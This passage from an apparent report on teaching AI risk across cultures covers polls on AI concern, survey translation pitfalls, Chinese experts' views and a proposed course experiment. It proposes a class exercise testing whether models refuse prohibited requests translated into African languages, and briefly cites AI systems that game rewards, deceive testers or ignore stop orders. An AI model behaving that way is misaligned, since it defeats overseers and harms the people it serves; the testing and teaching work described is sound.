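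No introductory course seems to have made this test a lesson. Neither Abriola's outline nor ILINA's mentions it, although it would fit in ILINA's week on audits and evaluations or in the workshops the Cape Town centre plans on testing models for weaknesses. The lesson would be easy to build. Each student could translate ten mildly prohibited requests into a language spoken at home, give both versions to the same model, and have a classmate judge the answers without knowing which requests were refused in English. A class in Nairobi could cover Swahili, Kikuyu, Luo and Somali in an afternoon, which few classes in Cambridge could do. Ten prompts per student would be too few to rank languages, but the results could show a developer where to test further. Segun and colleagues want permanent tests in more than 25 African languages, which will also need people to write prompts.

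## Whether the same arguments persuade in different countries

Opinion polls are weak evidence about which arguments will persuade students in other countries, because they mostly measure how worried people already are and which dangers they have in mind. People who defend the English framing abroad and people who want to replace it can both find polls that seem to support them. Yet students who are anxious about jobs could be unmoved by a lesson on loss of control, and students who are optimistic about AI could find it convincing the first time someone explains it. To find out whether an argument works abroad, researchers have to compare people who heard it with similar people who did not, and they have done very little of this.

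### How worried people already are

In 2026 Pew Research Center asked adults in 37 countries whether they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, more excited than concerned, or equally both. According to its report *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), across the countries a median of 37% were mainly concerned and 41% were equally concerned and excited. In nearly every country, more people were mainly concerned than mainly excited.

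Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports that a median of 40% of people in high-income countries were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 31% in middle-income countries. The medians for people who were mainly excited were almost identical, at 14% and 13%, so people in middle-income countries were less worried without being more enthusiastic. Concern in the United States was well above both medians. In June, 52% of Americans were mainly concerned and 9% mainly excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults concerned about AI*.

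*Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 34% of people were mainly concerned about AI the previous year, but that survey covered only 25 countries. Changes within one country are better evidence of a trend. Concern rose by nine percentage points in Sweden, eight in Poland and seven in the Netherlands. Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) reports that concern among Swedes under 35 nearly doubled in a year, from 24% to 45%. All these interviews took place before the Hugging Face attack in July, so the figures may already be too low.

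Gallup, another American polling company, published a much more positive result in September 2026 from a different set of 37 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) concludes that optimism outweighs concern. *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* (Cave) reports that an average of 72% of respondents felt curious, happy or excited about AI, while 41% felt worried, sad or angry. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 countries.

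Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the questions. Gallup's two percentages add up to 113, so at least 13% of people reported feelings of both kinds. Pew Research Center's question would have put many of them in the middle group. Gallup also counts curiosity as a positive feeling, although people can be curious about things that frighten them.

Seven Western high-income countries dominated Gallup's list of the most concerned countries: the United States, Britain, Ireland, Canada, New Zealand, Malta and the Netherlands. English is a main or official language in six of them. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports on a separate poll of nine Western countries, in which Australians, Britons, Canadians and Americans were more negative than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Many continental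 Europeans had no firm view. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, Poland, France, Italy and Hungary were neutral or did not know.

People in the countries that produced most of the introductory material are now among the most worried about AI in the world. An American teacher can often start from a fear students already have, but a teacher in Hanoi, where most students probably expect AI to improve their lives, has to explain why something so useful might also be dangerous.

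### The dangers people name

Jobs are the most common worry in these surveys. In 34 of the 37 countries Pew Research Center surveyed, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it. The median share expecting fewer jobs was 55% in high-income countries and 36% in middle-income ones. People in richer countries also worried more about inequality. In the US, 46% thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor, compared with 13% in Colombia.

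Both questions are about the economy, so someone could answer yes to both without ever having considered whether people could lose control of an AI system. Trust in AI is also a poor measure of that concern, because people might distrust a chatbot for getting train times wrong. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) summarises a survey that the school ran with the accounting firm KPMG in 47 countries, in which more than half the respondents were unwilling to trust AI. The interviews ended in January 2025, which is a long time ago for this subject.

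*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier surveys, lists loss of control among the public's main concerns, alongside jobs and privacy, but describes concern about existential risk as less common. It cites an American survey in which 34% thought high-level AI might be harmful and 12% feared a catastrophe.

More recent polling suggests that fear of extinction has become common, at least in the West. In September 2026 the research firm Public First asked people in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report on the poll, says that between 55% and 65% of respondents in each country thought this was almost certain or saw a substantial or moderate risk. On average, 12% thought it was almost certain. Between 22% and 33% saw a very low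 risk or none.

The word "moderate" makes the larger figure hard to interpret. About 26% chose it, and some may have meant one chance in a hundred while others meant one in three. Excluding them lowers the share to roughly a third. Still, the results differed by no more than ten points across countries with four main languages between them, so the idea of extinction is not confined to English speakers. Between 45% and 51% also thought AI had advanced far enough and that developers should pause.

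Public First's earlier poll covered a wider range of countries but asked a vaguer question. According to GZERO Media (2026), just over a third of respondents ranked AI development among their main concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. These respondents could have been thinking of jobs, deepfakes or extinction. None of these surveys gives a figure for fear of extinction in Africa, Latin America or China.

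| Survey | Sample | When | Subject of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | About 42,000 adults in 36 countries, plus two American samples | February to June 2026 | Concern or excitement about AI in daily life |
| Gallup | At least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries | Published September 2026 | Feelings about AI |
| Public First | More than 18,000 people in 15 countries | Published June 2026 | Main concerns for the next five years |
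| Public First for Politico | More than 2,000 people in each of six countries | 13 to 15 September 2026 | The chance that AI destroys humanity |
| Melbourne and KPMG | More than 48,000 people in 47 countries | November 2024 to January 2025 | Willingness to trust AI |

### How a survey can invent a national difference

Translation can change the meaning of a survey question. "Excited" is positive in English, but its French and Spanish cognates can suggest sexual arousal, and the German *aufgeregt* can mean nervous. A careful translator will choose something closer to "enthusiastic", which is a stronger claim, so fewer people may agree with it. Survey companies often have a second translator put the question back into English to look for mistakes, but this catches wrong words more reliably than slightly stronger ones.

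Even a well-translated question can leave people without an answer that fits their view. When Gallup tested a question about whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, many participants rejected the choice. One woman in India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Six years earlier, *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a survey of 10,005 people in eight countries including South Korea, India and Nigeria, found four sentiments whose balance varied by country. A single scale from worried to excited can't record the view of someone who mainly finds AI useful.

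The choice of people matters as much as the choice of words. Online panels miss people without internet access, who are often older, poorer and less familiar with AI. In Germany, 26% of people who had heard a lot about AI were mainly concerned, compared with 41% of those who had heard little or nothing. Suppose that a country has the same two rates and that 30% of its people have heard a lot. Its true level of concern is

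0.3 × 26 + 0.7 × 41 = 36.5%

If an online panel recruits too many well-informed people, making up 70% of the sample, the result falls to 30.5%. The country would seem six points calmer than an identical one where interviewers went from door to door. Pollsters can correct for this by giving some answers more weight, but only if they know how their panel differs from the population. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* used a mix of telephone, face-to-face and online interviews in its 2025 round. Mixing methods reaches more people but introduces another difference, because some may be reluctant to admit ignorance to an interviewer.

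Awareness of AI varies widely between countries. Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026) reports that 53% of people in Singapore had, compared with 4% in Bangladesh. People who have barely heard of AI are unlikely to have a settled opinion of it, and many say they don't. The median share who were not sure how AI would affect jobs was 34% in middle-income countries and 22% in high-income ones. If we exclude these people and treat the medians as if they described two typical countries, roughly 71% (55 ÷ 78) expected fewer jobs in the richer country and 55% (36 ÷ 66) in the poorer one. The gap between them shrinks from 19 points to 16, so uncertainty explains only a small part of it.

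Respondents in some cultures, including several in East Asia, also choose the middle of a rating scale more often, while those in others more readily choose the ends. If a pollster reports only the share who picked 6 or 7 out of 7, two equally worried countries can look very different. One remedy is to have everybody also rate the same invented person, described in what survey researchers call an anchoring vignette. For example, respondents might read, "Mina read about an AI system that ignored an order to stop, and she has slept badly for a week. How worried is she?" If the average answer is 5 in Seoul and 6 in Chicago, a respondent's own score of 5 probably indicates more worry in Seoul. This method works only if people in both places understand Mina's situation the same way.

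### China and the claim that East Asians fear AI less

Many people believe that East Asian cultures fear AI less than Western ones do, sometimes citing friendly robots in Japanese fiction or religious traditions that distinguish less sharply between people and things. Polls partly support this. In Gallup's survey, more than 90% of Chinese respondents expected AI mostly to improve daily life, while 36% of Americans saw it as mostly helpful. In South Korea, 61% told Pew Research Center they were equally concerned and excited and 21% said they were mainly excited, which leaves at most 18% mainly concerned.

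But around seven in ten South Koreans also expected AI to destroy jobs, and South Korea was among the countries most likely to predict greater inequality, so South Koreans are not especially optimistic about what AI will do. Either they think the benefits make up for the damage, or they tend to choose the middle answer. The review of earlier surveys also describes Japanese respondents who opposed using AI in childrearing and personal care. In 2026 concern was rising among young adults in Japan, Poland and Brazil.

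Optimism about AI is also common outside East Asia. More than two-thirds of people in Nigeria and Israel expected AI to improve daily life, and neither country has much in common culturally with China. Diego-Rosell told Cave that Western attitudes were the unusual ones. Economic conditions may explain more than tradition does. Edward Lim, who runs a start-up programme in Vietnam, thought people there were excited partly because Vietnamese workers were still cheap enough to compete with AI agents. He suspected that concern was growing in Singapore as people heard about agents going rogue. Young Swedes became far more worried in a single year, which is much too fast for deep cultural beliefs about machines to have changed.

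Culture may still affect what people want from AI. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Ge and colleagues asked Chinese, European American and African American participants about their ideal AI. Chinese participants thought it less important to control AI than European Americans did, and more important to feel connected to it. African Americans' answers resembled those of both other groups, so the differences were not simply between countries. A teacher in China therefore has reason to explain carefully what "control" means, but someone who wants a warm relationship with a household assistant could still be alarmed by a system that nobody can switch off.

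There is little evidence on how the Chinese public sees the danger from AI. As of late 2023, the available surveys were old, small or imprecise. One suggested that both the public and AI scholars saw an existential risk from AGI but still wanted developers to build it, presumably because they thought people could control it. That would fit Gallup's results, and also Lao Mein's report that his colleagues found AI risk interesting and then went back to work. Husan Chahal, who studies AI risk at the National Bureau of Asian Research, told Cave that many Asian governments present AI mainly as a tool for economic development, which does not mean they are unconcerned about catastrophe.

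Chinese experts' views are easier to study because they give speeches. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three prominent experts. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost control of rudimentary ones. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes a "45° law", under which safety and capability should improve at the same rate, forming a 45-degree line on a graph. Huang Tiejun distinguishes sudden dangers, such as the atomic bomb, from gradual ones, such as fertiliser pollution. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, but he has since argued for strengthening defences rather than limiting AI's capabilities.

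Most of these remarks were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, so the speakers were probably not trying to reassure foreigners. But they have to stay within the Communist Party's guidelines, and some may want to seem far-sighted. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products. The speeches are good evidence that a prominent scientist can warn a Chinese audience about losing control of AI without causing a scandal. No one seems to have asked whether the audiences became more worried.

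### What researchers know about persuasion

No one seems to have published an experiment testing the same AI risk lessons, in several languages, on randomly chosen groups in several countries. The closest evidence comes from Britain and the United States.

In 2025, the Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi published *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 British and American participants. They randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about present harms such as bias, or about its benefits. The headlines about extinction made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. People remained much more worried about the present harms.

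These experiments are the best available test of the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. They suggest that a course can probably teach loss of control without making students indifferent to surveillance or unfair welfare systems. But the experiments used headlines, which take seconds to read, and measured people's opinions rather than how funders or universities divide their money. Someone in Kampala who sees police cameras every day might also react differently from someone in Manchester.

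*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger change after a longer argument. Audience members at a Harvard book talk estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe if developers built advanced AI unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% before the talk to 70% afterwards, and 96% of those who answered afterwards agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

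Twenty points is a large change for one evening, but everyone heard the same talk, so there was no comparison group. Some people may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. The starting median of 50% also suggests the audience was already worried, as you might expect of people who chose to attend a talk about AI and extinction. The event included a two-sided conversation, which makes the result more interesting than a response to a speech alone, but nobody can tell which part changed people's minds.

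People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less. The correlation between familiarity and size of change was −0.38, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. If this also holds between countries, the same introductory lesson should change students' estimates more where few people have heard much about AI. But people familiar with the argument may have started with high estimates and so had less room to raise them, since someone already at 90% cannot go up by 20 points.

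Research on climate change shows that the same messages can be tested across many countries, and that their effects can be small. In a 2024 paper in *Science Advances*, Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 short messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The best one strengthened belief in climate change by 2.3%, and another raised support for climate policies by 2.6%. None made people work harder at a tedious task that funded tree planting, and several made them do less. A lesson that changes what people believe about AI could also leave their behaviour unchanged.

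### The missing experiment

An experiment on AI risk courses would need one course in at least two countries, such as Brazil and Japan, with two versions in each. The translated version keeps the example of the telephone company that rewards its chatbot for closing complaints. The adapted version uses a local example instead, which in Brazil could be a benefits office whose chatbot earns a point for every appeal it closes. Both versions explain reward misspecification, end with loss of control, and take the same number of hours. If the adapted version also made a different argument, the organisers could not tell whether the example or the argument had changed the result.

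Applicants would agree in advance to accept whichever course they were assigned. A computer would assign them at random to the translated course, the adapted course or a course of equal length on an unrelated subject. The existing course records lack random assignment. The third group could take the AI course a year later, so nobody would have to miss it.

To measure understanding, the organisers could give all students a case that appears in neither version of the course. For example, a hospital rewards an AI system for shortening its waiting list, and the system starts removing patients who miss a phone call. Students would then say whether a more capable system would solve the problem. A good answer would explain why it isn't enough for the system to understand what the hospital wants. Markers who don't know which version a student took would grade the answers. This avoids much of the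 trouble with rating scales, since a student who always chooses the middle of a scale can still explain the hospital's mistake.

The organisers would also have to decide beforehand what counts as action. For example, a future researcher might finish a technical project within a year, a civil servant might raise the subject in a policy paper, and a reporter might publish a story about it. The table gives hypothetical results for 900 people in each country, with 300 in each group.

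| Hypothetical result | Unrelated course | Translated course | Adapted course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: explained the hospital case | 20% | 50% | 55% |
| Brazil: took an agreed step within a year | 4% | 10% | 16% |
| Japan: took an agreed step within a year | 4% | 10% | 11% |

In both Brazil and Japan, the translated course raised action by six points (10 − 4), with a margin of error of about four, so the original argument evidently worked in both countries. In Brazil, adaptation raised action by another six points, with a margin of about five. It raised understanding by only five points, with a margin of eight, so that gain could easily be chance. The adaptation with the benefits office therefore seems to have made Brazilians more likely to act, without clearly helping them understand the problem better.

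Adaptation added six points in Brazil and one in Japan, but the margin of error on that five-point difference is about seven, so the results don't show that adaptation matters more in Brazil. Comparing the effect of adaptation between two countries takes roughly four times as many people as measuring it in one country with the same precision. Organisers with money for 900 students would learn more by testing two versions in one country than by spreading the same students across several.

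In practice, the margins of error would be even wider, because students learn in groups and one gifted facilitator can improve the results of a whole class. The organisers would also have to count dropouts. If 100 of the 300 students left the translated course because it bored them, the results from the 200 who stayed would make it look better than it was.

Testing a 20-minute online lesson first would be cheaper. Researchers could recruit a few thousand people in each country, randomly assign them different openings, and test them immediately afterward and again a month later. One group could begin with a chatbot that deceived its testers, as CeSIA would prefer, and another with the theory. In China, a third group could begin with Zhang's remark about rudimentary machines. Researchers could learn which opening people still understand a month later, though not whether a 12-week course changes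 careers.
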